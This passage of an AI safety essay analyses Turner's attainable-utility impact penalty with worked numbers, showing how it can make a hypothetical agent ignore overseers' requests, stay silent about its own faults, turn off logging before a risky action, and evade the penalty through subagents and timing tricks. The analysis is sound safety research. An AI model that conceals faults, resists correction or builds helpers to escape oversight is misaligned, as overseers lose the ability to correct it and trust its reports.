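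Temporary restrictions cause a different problem. Suppose the administrator withdraws the agent's access at one o'clock and will restore it automatically at three. If the agent prevents the withdrawal, it keeps full access for those two hours. But by evening its power is 10 either way, so a penalty that compares power at the end of the day is zero.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* partly anticipates this. It proposes calculating one penalty immediately after the action and another at the end of the plan, then using the larger, to catch effects that fade before then. This would catch an agent that blocks the withdrawal at the last moment, when idling for one more step would mean losing access, but not one that arranges the block at noon. If the agent idled at noon, it could still arrange the block a minute later, and by the end of the plan access would have returned anyway, so neither penalty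 would capture the block's effect. The post's mathematics treats deactivation as permanent, and the post lists how an agent might reason about being shut off and reactivated as another flaw.

### After the restriction takes effect

Once the withdrawal has happened, the stepwise baseline moves to the agent's new position. If the agent now does nothing, its power stays at 6, so regaining the other 4 units incurs a penalty of 2. Regaining them could add at most 1 in task reward, and less as the afternoon goes on. The penalty no longer depends on the agent's earlier power of 10. Overseers can therefore tighten a restriction in stages, with each stage becoming the baseline for the next.

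With the starting-state baseline, the restricted agent remains 4 units below its original power and incurs a penalty for the difference. It can remove that penalty only by regaining access, so it has a reason to try, with or without permission, even after the restriction has taken effect.

The moving baseline also has an awkward consequence when overseers want to *restore* access. Suppose the administrator realises at five past one that she has restricted the wrong agent, while the payoffs are still about 3 with full access and 2 without. What the agent does depends on how she gives the access back:

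| How access returns | Net payoff from having it back | Net payoff from staying restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, unless the agent blocks it | 3 | 0 |
| Only if the agent accepts before the offer expires | 1 | 2 |
| Through an offer that stays open | About 3 | 2 |

If she switches the access back on, the agent's power returns to 10 by default and the agent incurs no penalty. Blocking the restoration would leave its power 4 units below the new baseline. The symmetric penalty helps here because it discourages the agent from interfering with her decision in either direction.

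If the agent has to confirm the restoration within a few minutes, doing nothing leaves its power at 6. Confirming raises its power to 10, which incurs a penalty of 2 for a gain of only 1, so the agent ignores the offer. The penalty is the same whether the agent accepts power offered by the administrator or takes it without asking, because the formula doesn't include permission.

No value of λ solves this if the original restriction and the expiring offer involve the same power and reward. The agent accepts the restriction only if λ · ΔP is greater than G, and it accepts the offer only if λ · ΔP is less than G. Overseers can avoid the problem by restoring access themselves, for example by loading the credential directly into the agent's environment.

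An offer that stays open is different because it already counts as power. An agent pursuing an auxiliary goal could accept the offer at any time, so its attainable utility is almost as high before accepting as afterwards, and the penalty for accepting is very small.

The same is true of access that the administrator forgot to remove. Suppose the agent's old credential still works from a cached copy. The agent could use that copy at any time, so its measured power has hardly fallen, and the penalty for using it to get back into the tables is therefore small. The moving baseline discourages the agent from undoing a restriction only if undoing it would be difficult or the opportunity would soon pass.

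## Does it discourage an agent from handing back resources or reporting its own faults?

An imposed restriction takes effect even if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise inaction baseline already includes it, and the penalty discourages the agent from resisting. A requested restriction reduces the agent's power only if the agent complies, so the penalty discourages compliance instead.

Suppose that at one o'clock the administrator asks the data-merging agent to release half of its machines and delete its copy of one credential, instead of withdrawing them herself. The numbers are the same as before, so complying lowers the agent's power from 10 to 6 and its payoff from 3 to 2. The penalty for complying is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which leaves the agent with 0. If it ignores the request, it gets the full 3 with no penalty. An agent without any penalty would also prefer to ignore the request, but the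 difference would be only 1 (3 versus 2). The symmetric penalty triples that difference to 3.

If G is the task reward at stake and ΔP is the power at stake, blocking a restriction the administrator imposes changes the agent's total by G − λ · ΔP, while complying with one she requests changes it by −(G + λ · ΔP). Raising λ therefore makes the agent more willing to accept restrictions she imposes and less willing to carry out those she requests.

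The factor of three depends on these particular numbers. For the credential that opens the customer table, where the reward at stake was 3 and the power only 0.2, the penalty raises what the agent loses by complying from 3 to 3.1, and the agent would refuse with or without it. The penalty matters most for resources that the agent doesn't need. Suppose the administrator asks for some idle machines that account for 1 unit of power and none of the task reward. An agent without a penalty has no reason to keep them, so the slightest incentive would be enough to make it hand them over. The symmetric penalty makes the machines worth 0.5 to the agent, so it keeps them.

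The same penalty also makes the agent less likely to rent spare machines in the first place, since renting them raises its power. But this doesn't help with resources the agent received at the start of the job, such as a budget that turns out to be larger than it needs.

### Backing a request with enforcement

If an agent ignores a request, the overseer may enforce it. Let p be the probability that the administrator withdraws the same access herself if the agent does nothing. Ignoring her has an expected payoff of 3 − p. The agent's expected power if it does nothing is 10 − 4p, so complying lowers its power by only 4(1 − p) and incurs a penalty of 2(1 − p). Subtracting this penalty from the payoff of 2 for complying leaves 2p.

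| Probability of enforcement | Ignoring the request | Complying | Gap | Gap with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent refuses unless enforcement is certain, in which case it is indifferent. This is also true without the penalty, because an agent that faces the same loss either way might as well wait and see. The penalty triples what it would take to get the agent to agree at every probability of enforcement below 1.

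A harsher threat can still fail to make the agent comply. Suppose the administrator threatens to take twice as much if she has to enforce the request, which would leave the agent with a power of 2 and a payoff of 1. If she is 80% likely to do it, ignoring her is worth 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. An agent without a power penalty would comply and get 2. But the symmetric agent's expected power if it does nothing is now 3.6, and complying would leave it with 6. It is penalized 1.2 for this gain of 2.4 units, so complying is worth only 0.8 and it still refuses.

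Changing the probability of enforcement doesn't make the threat work. Below 50%, complying lowers both the agent's reward and its power. Above 50%, complying protects some reward but also some power, and the penalty on that power is twice the reward. The penalty outweighs the reward when λ · ΔP > G, which is also the condition for the agent to accept imposed restrictions, so a penalty strong enough for that purpose also makes threats of this kind ineffective. A threat to deduct task reward without reducing the agent's power would still work, though at an 80% chance of enforcement the deduction would have to exceed 0.75 instead of 0.25.

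Automatic revocation does work. If a bank will reverse the payment at one o'clock, or a server will reject the credential from then on, the restriction is part of what happens when the agent does nothing. The agent then has no reason to block it, but also no reason to comply early and lose an hour's work. The request serves as advance notice, and the overseer gets the resources back at the deadline without the agent's help.

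The penalty helps somewhat even when enforcement is uncertain. With p at 0.9, hiding the funds so that nobody could recover them would earn the agent 3, minus a penalty of 1.8 for the extra power, for a net of 1.2. Ignoring the request is worth 2.1, so the agent neither hands the money over nor hides it, and the administrator can collect it if she has the means.

All of this holds only if the comparison extends past the deadline. An agent that looks only one idle step ahead counts on being able to block the revocation a minute later, so it incurs the full penalty of 2 for complying at noon, even if enforcement would otherwise be certain. The one-step comparison that made the learning agent in Correction disable its switch would therefore also make an agent hold on to what people ask it to return.

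### What scaling does to the two penalties

Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's total ability under inaction, so blocking an imposed cut is penalized more than complying with a requested cut of the same size. Suppose a cut would reduce the agent's power from 10 to 6. If the cut is imposed and the agent has only one last chance to block it, doing nothing leaves the agent with 6 and blocking leaves it with 10, so the penalty for blocking is 4/6 of λ. If the administrator only asks for the cut, doing nothing leaves the agent with 10 and complying leaves it with 6, so the penalty for complying is 4/10 of λ.

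| Power after the restriction | Penalty for blocking an imposed cut | Penalty for complying with a request |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 λ | 0.2 λ |
| 6 | 0.67 λ | 0.4 λ |
| 2 | 4 λ | 0.8 λ |

The difference favours the overseer. The penalty for blocking grows without limit as the imposed cut gets deeper, while the penalty for complying can never exceed λ, because an agent can't give up more than everything it has. If the whole job is worth 1, as in the gridworlds, the agent would gain a third by blocking the cut in the running example. Stopping it takes a λ above 0.5, rather than the 0.83 that a scaling term of 10 would require, so the default of 0.67 is high enough.

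But scaling can't turn the penalty for complying into a reward. At the default λ, complying lowers the agent's task reward by about 0.33 and adds a penalty of about 0.27, so the penalty nearly doubles the agent's disincentive to comply instead of tripling it.

### Accepting restrictions without seeking them

Part of this reluctance is deliberate, because the designers don't want an agent that shuts itself down unprompted. An agent that deletes its own credentials for no reason works poorly. The penalty also makes an agent less willing to give up its machines to anyone who asks, which would make it easy to sabotage.

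But the formula contains nothing that separates these cases from compliance with an overseer. Its inputs are the agent's situation, the action and the alternative of doing nothing. A message from the administrator is part of the situation, but it affects the penalty only if it changes what the agent predicts will follow from inaction. If she cannot enforce her request, deleting the credential because she asked has the same penalty as deleting it on a whim.

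This conflicts with a requirement in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that an impact measure "should not decrease corrigibility in any circumstance". The post defines corrigibility as an agent's propensity to accept correction and deactivation, and it marks the requirement as met, on a scale that runs from "probably true" to "provably true". Under broader definitions, a corrigible agent would preferably also help people who are trying to correct it. Even under the narrower definition, a request to return resources seems to be a form of correction, and the penalty makes the agent less likely to accept it.

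The post's formal result on preserving corrigibility doesn't cover this case, because it concerns agents that already prefer doing nothing to disabling or pressing their switch. Suppose an agent's designers have added a reward of 2 for obeying requests. Without the penalty, complying is worth 4 and ignoring the request is worth 3, so the agent complies. Adding the penalty lowers the value of complying to 2, so the agent ignores the request.

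### Reporting a fault

Reporting a fault can amount to asking for a restriction. Suppose the agent discovers that its matching rule has merged the records of different customers who share a name. If it tells the administrator, she will halve its compute and withdraw one credential while she investigates. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that she finds the error herself and imposes the same restriction.

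Staying silent has an expected payoff of 2.8. Reporting has a payoff of 2, but it lowers the agent's expected power from 9.2 to 6, and the resulting penalty of 1.6 reduces the payoff to 0.4. Staying silent is therefore better for the agent by 2.4, compared with 0.8 without the penalty. Reporting might also help with the task, since the administrator could repair the matching rule, but for the agent to report the error, that benefit would have to be worth three times as much as without the penalty.

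People who oversee others often deal with this by being more lenient with those who own up. Suppose the administrator restricts the agent in 20% of cases if it reports a fault and in 60% if it doesn't. An agent without a penalty would report, since reporting is worth 2.8 and staying silent is worth 2.4. For the symmetric agent, reporting also raises its expected power from 7.6 to 9.2. The penalty of 0.8 on that gain reduces the value of reporting to 2, which is less than 2.4, so the agent stays silent. Leniency fails for the same reason as the threat of harsher enforcement. The agent avoids changing the chance of a restriction in either direction, and a report that the administrator acts on will nearly always change it.

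The 2018 version of the method discourages reporting further. In that version, the agent adds up the penalties for its past actions and deducts the total from any plan that involves acting, but not from a plan to do nothing. This stops it from repeating a slightly harmful action indefinitely, as if each time were the first. But sending a report is also an action. Once the accumulated penalties exceed 1, the most that any task can earn, every plan that includes a report is worth less than doing nothing, even though overseers would most want to hear from agents with penalties this large.

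### Approval incentives

The designers hope that such an agent would rarely have much to confess, because the approval incentive should keep it from doing things that people would object to. *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests that people could strengthen that incentive by committing in advance not to shut the agent down until its planning period ends, it signals that a built-in failsafe has triggered, or they observe bad behaviour. A well-behaved agent then expects to keep running, so anything that would get it caught misbehaving would greatly change its power. Turner speculates that this would give the agent a limited awareness of human values without anyone having to specify them.

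Suppose a careless shortcut would earn the data agent an extra 0.3, and let d be the probability that the administrator notices and withdraws its access. An agent without the penalty expects to lose d in task reward, so it takes the shortcut whenever d is below 0.3. The symmetric agent also expects a penalty of 2d, which brings its total expected loss to 3d. This improves its behavior, because it takes the shortcut only when d is below 0.1.

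However, the agent still takes the shortcut when discovery is unlikely enough. A higher λ lowers that threshold but can't bring it to zero. Turner acknowledges this in the post, but presents it as a limit on how much harm to expect, since an agent will cause small, bad impacts only if it is "practically sure we won't find out". This is less reassuring for overseers who depend on the agent's own reports, because an agent that expects to keep quiet later can also expect a lower chance of discovery now.

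The problem gets worse if the administrator promises in advance to leave the agent alone until she observes a fault. A restriction is then very unlikely if the agent stays silent about a well-hidden fault, but nearly certain if it confesses. That difference in probability is about as large as it can be, and so is the penalty for reporting. The promise gives the agent a stronger reason to behave well, but also a stronger reason to stay silent if it has behaved badly.

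### Concealment and intent verification

Silence requires no effort, but an agent might also work to keep people from finding out what it does. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists concealment among the tactics that could get around the penalty. The agent wants to take an action that people would react to, and their reaction would change what it can attain, so it hides the action to reduce the reaction.

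The stepwise baseline discourages an agent from covering up a risky action afterwards, but not from preparing to escape notice beforehand. Suppose the risky way of merging records has a 10% chance of provoking the withdrawal, as before, because the administrator might see it in the activity log. If the agent has already used the method, deleting the log entry would raise its expected power by 0.4 compared with idling. The penalty would be 0.2 and the gain only 0.1, so it leaves the entry alone. But if the agent turns logging off before using the method, its power hardly changes, because there is nothing in the log for anyone to react to. It can then use the method without any expected reaction, and so without a penalty for that step either.

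Turner proposes intent verification as a remedy. An agent working towards its goal should take an action only if the action makes that goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The agent therefore compares its attainable utility for its own task after each small action with what it would be after idling. Any action that doesn't strictly increase this utility gets an extra penalty of 1.01, which is enough to rule it out. This would catch the agent that built a device to slow itself down so that its path to seizing control looked harmless, since an agent that cared only about its task would have no use for such a device.

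Concealment from an overseer is harder to catch. Turning off the log protects the agent's access, and access helps it merge records, so an agent with no penalty might do the same. If every minute counts, turning the log off now is also better for the task than idling and turning it off later. The action therefore passes intent verification, which targets behaviour that only makes sense as a way of avoiding the penalty. Hiding a fault to keep one's credentials also makes sense as a way of finishing the job. Turner leaves open whether some bad behaviour might escape both the penalty and the test, and this seems to be an example.

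The test applies only to actions, and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so the agent can stay silent about its faults without penalty. If reporting a fault would lose the agent its permissions, or if it is asked to return funds, complying makes its task less attainable, so it fails the test and incurs the extra 1.01 penalty. The agent would never do either unless its task reward for complying was large enough to make complying better for the task.

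For cases where actions are too coarse to test one by one, Turner suggests a second version. The agent would consider only actions that an ordinary maximiser of its goal would choose, and would stop when the plan's impact became too large. This also excludes reports that would set back the agent's goal, because an ordinary maximiser wouldn't make them. Turner concedes that even the first version may be too strict, but he prefers that to its being too lax. Strictness makes sense when the danger is that the agent does too much, but here the danger is that it fails to hand back resources or report its own faults.

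### Making reports automatic

Overseers can handle reports the way they handle requests, by arranging for the information to reach them unless the agent intervenes. If software outside the agent's control sends every error to the administrator at one o'clock, the resulting restriction is part of the inaction baseline. The agent then has no more reason to suppress the message than to block the restriction itself.

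The failsafe in the 2018 design triggers when the small reference action used to scale the penalty appears to have no impact. It then puts a penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing. The post suggests having the agent indicate that it has entered this mode, so that people can take it offline. If sending the signal is one of the agent's own actions, the failsafe penalises that too, so the signal would have to come from the surrounding software.

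A regular all-clear message works less well. Suppose the administrator restricts the agent unless it confirms by one o'clock that it has found no faults. If the comparison runs past the deadline, doing nothing leaves the agent with a power of 6, so sending the message counts as a gain of 4. The agent nets 1 by sending the message and 2 by staying silent. It therefore won't send an all-clear, true or false, and the administrator restricts it even when it has no faults.

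Checks on an agent's records can catch some of what the agent leaves out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes "unsurfaced errors" in present-day coding assistants, in which a tool's output contains an error, a timeout or a failed command, and the assistant's summary omits it while claiming success. These assistants don't need an AUP penalty to behave like this, so the category isn't evidence about what the penalty does. A reviewer can detect such omissions by comparing the summary with the record. The wrongly merged customers would be harder to find that way, because every command succeeded and the log contains no error.

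## Does penalising only increases in power solve the problem?

A symmetric penalty makes an agent reluctant to hand back resources because the penalty counts losses of power, so designers could penalise only increases. Turner proposed this in 2020 as one of several changes meant to make AUP work for superhuman systems. In the running example, the data-merging agent now gets 2 instead of 0 if it releases its machines and deletes its credential when the administrator asks. It still gets 3 if it ignores her, so the task gives it a reason to refuse even though the penalty no longer adds to its reluctance.

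The same change affects the other cases differently. In the table below, λ is still 0.5 per unit of power, and each number is the agent's payoff from doing what the administrator wants minus its payoff from the alternative. The agent cooperates only if the number is positive.

| What the administrator wants | No penalty | Symmetric | Increases-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a withdrawal she imposes | −1 | 1 | 1 |
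| Comply with a request she can't enforce | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Release idle machines worth 1 unit of power | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Report a fault that will lead to a restriction | −0.8 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Report a fault when she is lenient | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Comply when she threatens a deeper cut | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In the first four rows, the increases-only penalty does as well as the better of the two alternatives. It still discourages the agent from blocking restrictions that the administrator imposes, because blocking them raises the agent's power. It also takes a smaller bonus to get the agent to comply with an unenforced request. Slightly more than 1 is enough, whereas a symmetric penalty requires more than 3.

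The results in the last two rows are no better than under the symmetric penalty, because leniency and threats still leave a cooperative agent with extra power, which the formula counts as a gain. For the same reason, the agent still ignores an expiring offer of restored access and won't send a regular all-clear message.

The change also weakens the approval incentive. The agent is no longer penalised for losing access, so it takes the careless shortcut whenever the administrator has less than a 30% chance of noticing, rather than less than 10%.

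### Turner's revised formula

These sums change only the shape of the penalty. Turner's own version, the fifth equation in his 2020 post, changes four things at once:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · max(0, E[V_R(s′) | a] − E[V_R(s′) | ∅]) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

Here s′ is the agent's situation one step later. E[V_R(s′) | a] is the task reward the agent can expect to get from then on if it takes action a now, and E[V_R(s′) | ∅] is the same quantity if it does nothing now.

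The R in V_R is the agent's own task, which replaces the auxiliary goals. Turner made this change because a clever agent could become much better at its task without becoming better at the auxiliary goals. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and limits the agent to its original chance of survival whenever the agent starts pursuing survival for its own sake. The agent could then gain as much power as it liked for its task, and the penalty would stay at zero. An agent can't do this when the task and the auxiliary goal are the same.

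The change also rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. An agent seeks power to do better at its own task, so Turner argues that penalising it for becoming more able to do that task should remove the motive.

Both terms in the numerator start from the next step, so they leave out the reward for the current action. The agent therefore gets no penalty for merging records for a minute, provided that doesn't improve what it can do afterwards. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that leaving out the current reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to get as much immediate reward as it can.

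Because of the max(0, …), the formula doesn't penalise losses. Turner gives two reasons for this. First, the agent is already trying to earn task reward, so it doesn't need a penalty to stop it from ruining its own prospects. Second, designers want the agent to be able to follow mild plans, which often lower the best result it could still achieve. For example, the agent might use up a one-time opportunity or work more slowly than it could.

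Turner's point about task reward also explains why the revision can't make an agent return access it has been given. An agent rewarded for merging records has a reason not to discard its credentials before it finishes, and it has the same reason not to return them to the administrator.

### How the new scaling treats restrictions

The denominator is the task reward the agent would lose by idling for one step instead of taking its best action. Turner chose it so that the penalty would stay meaningful for very capable agents, whose measured power barely changes even when they are confined. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and Turner's rule tells the agent to do nothing.

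Suppose the agent has one last chance to block the one o'clock withdrawal. It can attain 3 if it blocks and 2 if it idles, so the numerator is 1. If blocking is its best action, the denominator is also 1, and the penalty is λ. The penalty for blocking a complete shutdown would also be λ, because the numerator and denominator would both be 3. So the agent accepts a restriction whenever λ is greater than the task reward it would save by blocking.

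This fixes one weakness of the original penalty. For the credential that opens the customer table, λ now only has to exceed 3 instead of 15, and the designers don't have to find auxiliary goals that involve the table.

However, the penalty now also depends on what else the agent could do at that moment. If it could instead take over a large computing cluster and raise its total to 12, the denominator would be 10 and the penalty for blocking the withdrawal would fall to λ/10. A commenter on Turner's post raised the general problem that moderately good actions incur only a small penalty when an extremely good action is available, so an agent has a reason to create such situations. Turner replied that limiting the size of the reward might prevent this and that experiments could partly test for it.

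The scaling also penalises ordinary preparation heavily. Sorting a table to speed up a later merge brings no immediate reward, but it improves the agent's prospects compared with idling. If it is the best available action, its penalty is also about λ. A λ of just over 1 would stop the agent from blocking the withdrawal, but a job with a reward of 3 could then include at most two such steps, because the penalties for three would exceed the reward.

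Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the paper about optimal policies, worked out the general case for a world without chance events in which reward depends only on the agent's state. If the agent follows the best plan for its task, the fraction in the penalty equals 1/γ at every step, whether or not the plan gains much power. If designers replace the denominator with a constant and inaction leaves the world unchanged, the penalty is in effect proportional to how good the agent's state is for the task. Shah thought both versions had more in common with satisficing (settling for a good enough result) than with measuring power.

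Shah also doubted that an agent could pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who is told to make many paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, or find a better source of steel to reduce defects. The revised formula would count both as gains in power if they let the factory make more paperclips later.

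Turner planned to choose λ by starting with a large value and lowering it until the agent did something reasonably useful. This avoids catastrophe only if the formula penalises catastrophic plans much more heavily than useful ones, and he suggested at least ten times as heavily. Since the penalty at each step is generally no more than about λ, a catastrophic plan can reach that ratio only if it has more penalised steps or is closer to optimal at each step. A single step that seizes a great deal of power is penalised no more than the best step of an ordinary job.

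Even a good limit on an AI system's impact might not last. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner compared the allowed impact to a knob and predicted that competing firms would turn it up too far.

### The gridworld check

Turner tested the revised formula on Correction, a gridworld in which an agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch. The earlier learning agent, which compares acting with one step of inaction, disables the switch when λ is 1 or less. The revised agent does so only when λ is 0.125 or less, so it leaves the switch alone over a wider range of values of λ.

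This doesn't show that ignoring losses helped, because the revision also changes the auxiliary goal, the treatment of immediate reward and the scaling. A λ of 0.125 also means different things in the two formulas.

Ignoring losses would probably have made the earlier agent worse on this level. Almost all of its penalty came from the loss of ability when the episode ends at the goal. Removing only the penalty on losses would have left just the tiny penalty for disabling the switch. In the earlier example with a single auxiliary goal, the agent would then have disabled the switch at any λ below about 249.

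The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from the new scaling. Turner explains that the revised agent is penalised for following the best route before it reaches the goal, but not for completing the level. In a level where only the goal earns reward, each step of that route has a penalty of about λ, and so does disabling the switch. A threshold of 0.125 would fit a route with about eight penalised steps, though Turner doesn't give a count.

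If this is right, the agent leaves the switch alone because the penalty for the whole trip exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. It would then also stay where it is in a level of the same size without an off-switch. Turner left open whether the formula produces useful but mild behaviour in richer worlds. One critic proposed testing this in an environment where an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while also taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, the agent would have to put the strawberry on the plate without taking over at some setting of λ, instead of switching directly from doing nothing to taking over as λ falls.

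### Damage that no longer counts

The same critic, Victoria Krakovna, objected more strongly to how the revision handles side effects. She led the work on relative reachability and commented on Turner's post as Vika. She argued that AUP with random auxiliary goals can easily discourage side effects by penalising losses, while the revised measure "cannot avoid side effects even in principle".

Suppose the data-merging agent deletes an archive of the original customer records to free disk space. Its task doesn't need the archive, but several random auxiliary goals might, and the agent can no longer achieve any that do. A symmetric penalty counts this loss, but an increases-only penalty doesn't. Even a symmetric penalty would miss the damage if it measured only the agent's ability to do its own task, because deleting the archive doesn't affect how many records the agent can merge.

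Turner and colleagues had some evidence of this from SafeLife, the larger game in which AUP had reduced side effects. When they used the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, the agent caused about as much damage as one without a penalty, because changes in its ability to do the task didn't correlate with side effects.

Krakovna's most serious example was an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory, where an accidental escape could cause a pandemic. The pandemic wouldn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, so it would carry no penalty, but reading a biology textbook would be penalised. In an interview with AXRP (2021), she also said that the AI in the standard paperclip story turns the Earth into paperclips as a side effect of pursuing its goal. On that view, a measure that can't detect side effects could also miss catastrophes.

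Turner agreed that the revised measure would do badly in SafeLife and called such approaches "wildly inappropriate" for that class of problems. He had designed it for superintelligent agents, where he thought the main danger was power-seeking. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would avoid doing so as long as people had power over it. He also noted that an advanced agent might evade the random-goal penalty by using a device that kept its measured abilities constant, and he conceded that critics had given good arguments that his preliminary equations didn't work as well as he would like.

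His answer about vases depends on people noticing the damage and responding. This is the same approval incentive, and it is weaker under an increases-only penalty. The administrator would have to notice the missing archive often enough that the expected loss of task reward deters the agent.

Dropping the penalty on losses also removes part of the original case for measuring the agent's abilities instead of people's. Turner told AXRP that if people can still correct an agent and the agent can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how badly things can go for people. A penalty on gains supports the first condition but not the second, because an agent that gains no power can still destroy something the right goal would have needed.

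### Helpers and self-imposed limits

Both penalty shapes also let the agent keep the penalty low by limiting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future. A forum participant called Ofer raised this problem, and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong developed it in detail. Armstrong usually illustrates it with a subagent, a helper that the agent builds to pursue the task on its behalf.

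It isn't enough for the agent to build an ordinary helper when the penalty measures its own task. A helper that merges records raises the amount of reward the agent can expect, so the formula counts it as a gain. Armstrong's construction gets around this with a timing trick, much like the delaying device that a commenter described in 2018. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build the helper. It programs the helper as follows:

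- if the helper is finished after exactly N turns, it restrains the agent for one turn and then starts on the task;
- if it is finished after N + 1 turns, it starts on the task immediately.

In the data job, suppose the agent starts at noon and needs ten minutes to set up a helper on an outside server. If it works without a break, the helper is ready at 12:10, freezes the agent for a minute and starts merging records at 12:11. If the agent pauses for a minute, the helper is ready at 12:11 and starts merging immediately. The expected reward is the same either way, so continuing to build never counts as a gain over doing nothing for a minute.

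Once the helper is running, the original agent does nothing for the rest of the day, so its action always matches the baseline and its penalty is always zero. The helper has no penalty of its own and can rent machines or copy credentials freely. When the administrator withdraws the original agent's access at one o'clock, the agent lets her, but the work continues on a system she hasn't restricted.

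The construction depends on Armstrong's assumption that building the helper is only close to the best plan for the task. If it were exactly the best plan, idling for a minute would be just as good, so the denominator would be zero and Turner's rule would make the agent idle.

#### Does ignoring losses make this easier?

With a symmetric penalty, the helper has to cancel the gain exactly. Suppose the agent makes a mistake and the helper waits five minutes instead of one. Continuing to build is now worse than pausing, so the agent is penalised for losing power. An increases-only penalty doesn't apply to losses, so the agent can restrict itself too much without being penalised. The agent loses four minutes of work but no longer has to predict the helper's effect exactly.

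An earlier example in Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) shows the difference more starkly. A robot has to walk down a long corridor to press a blue button. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that would let it teleport anywhere, and the auxiliary goal is to reach a red button accessible only by teleporting. A large enough penalty keeps the robot exactly two moves from the nearest device, so it zigzags down the corridor without gaining power.

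But the robot can also build a helper without moving closer to a device. The helper then goes straight to a device, teleports to the blue button and completes the task. If the penalty counts only gains, the helper can take the original robot apart, since a dismantled robot has no power to gain. If the penalty also counts losses, the helper must first commit to carrying the robot to the red button within two turns if it ever asks. The robot never asks, but the commitment keeps its measured ability the same. A symmetric penalty therefore makes the workaround more complicated but doesn't prevent it.

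Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, found that the baseline also matters. With the stepwise inaction baseline, a helper can defeat a penalty on gains, losses or both, because the original agent incurs no penalty once it stops acting. The older inaction baseline, which compares the present with never having acted, makes the penalty on losses harder to defeat. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent would have to give up its legs because the helper has none. The penalty on losses would then apply for as long as the agent could not reach the red button, unless the helper still obeyed its orders. The penalty on gains still fails under this baseline.

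An agent may be able to avoid the penalty without a helper. In another of Armstrong's gridworlds, the shortest route to the goal passes close to a red button, and the agent is penalised for becoming better able to reach it. If the agent first disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can go straight past without penalty, because it could never turn towards the button. A symmetric measure would penalise the agent for giving up that ability, but a measure that counts only gains would not.

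This simpler version works when the auxiliary goals differ from the task. The data-merging agent could delete its credentials for every other system and then take over many machines that can only merge records, and its ability to pursue the other goals would stay low. Turner's revised formula would penalise this because the agent has become much better at merging, so the agent would need something like the timing trick to get around that formula.

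Penalising only increases in power creates a difficulty for the administrator, because an agent is then not penalised for giving up abilities, whether it does so to comply with a restriction or to disguise a gain in power.

#### Can designers close the loophole?

One possible response is to include the helper's abilities in the penalty. Armstrong objects that designers would have to define in advance what counts as a helper, and that a helper needn't be intelligent. It could be a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards a button. Almost anything useful the agent does will incur some penalty, so a helper is worth building whenever it reduces the total, even if the total doesn't reach zero.

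A commenter suggested starting with a high penalty, so that the agent never acquires the power to build a helper. Armstrong replied that the agent has this potential from the beginning, and that his examples show how it can turn potential power into actual power without being penalised at any step.

Turner accepted the basic problem. He first pointed out that people had repeatedly announced fatal flaws in AUP that turned out to be fixable design choices. Armstrong answered that many proposed impact measures had also looked sound until somebody broke them, though he was surprised that the protection against losses had held up under the older baseline. Turner later commented that he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the loophole had no clean solution, but that he hadn't yet thought very hard about solving it.

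## Should a restriction chosen by an overseer count as an impact at all?

Whether a penalty counts gains, losses or both, it depends on a measure of power that doesn't distinguish losses by their cause. The data-merging agent can no longer open the customer table if the administrator revokes its credential or if a disk failure destroys the credential. Its attainable utilities fall by the same amount in both cases, although the administrator chose only the first.

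### The agent's abilities as a proxy for everyone's

The difficulty comes from a substitution early in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The post starts from the intuition that a bad impact is a "decrease in our ability to achieve our goals". It then drops "bad", so that impact becomes any change in that ability. Finally, it replaces our ability with the agent's, partly for simplicity and partly because, Turner reports, this leads to more desirable behaviour.

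The proxy works when an event affects the agent and people in the same way. A burnt-out server is useless to the agent and to everyone else in the company. But when the administrator takes back half the compute, the agent loses options and she doesn't. She may even gain some, since she can now use the machines for another job.

A defender could reply that only the agent's behaviour matters, whatever the measure is supposed to represent. One commenter on Turner's 2018 post was dissatisfied with such replies. When the commenter described a case where the measure seemed strange, Turner would answer that another part of the design prevented any harm. The commenter thought that if a measure doesn't capture the underlying concept, there may well be a harmful case that nobody has found yet.

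### A supervisor's signal or an obstacle

The off-switch level contains such a case, because the switch could be a mere obstacle instead of a supervisor's signal. Krakovna raised this ambiguity in 2018 and added that an older level, Safe Interruptibility, has the same problem. DeepMind (2017) explained when presenting that level that people may need to turn an agent off for maintenance, for upgrades or because the agent is about to cause harm. Knowing those reasons would help an agent decide whether to cooperate, but according to Krakovna, the agent has no information about them in that level.

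*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that only the decreases-only penalties failed, as in the Correction experiment. But it also warns that penalising differences can impede desirable changes more than penalising decreases alone, which is a drawback of treating every obstacle as a signal.

In the data job, suppose a failing power supply will shut down half of the machines at one o'clock and corrupt one credential. The agent can prevent this by switching to a spare supply. The numbers are the same as for the administrator's withdrawal, so under the stepwise inaction baseline the agent nets 1 by switching and 2 by letting the supply fail. It therefore lets the supply fail, although the administrator would want it to switch.

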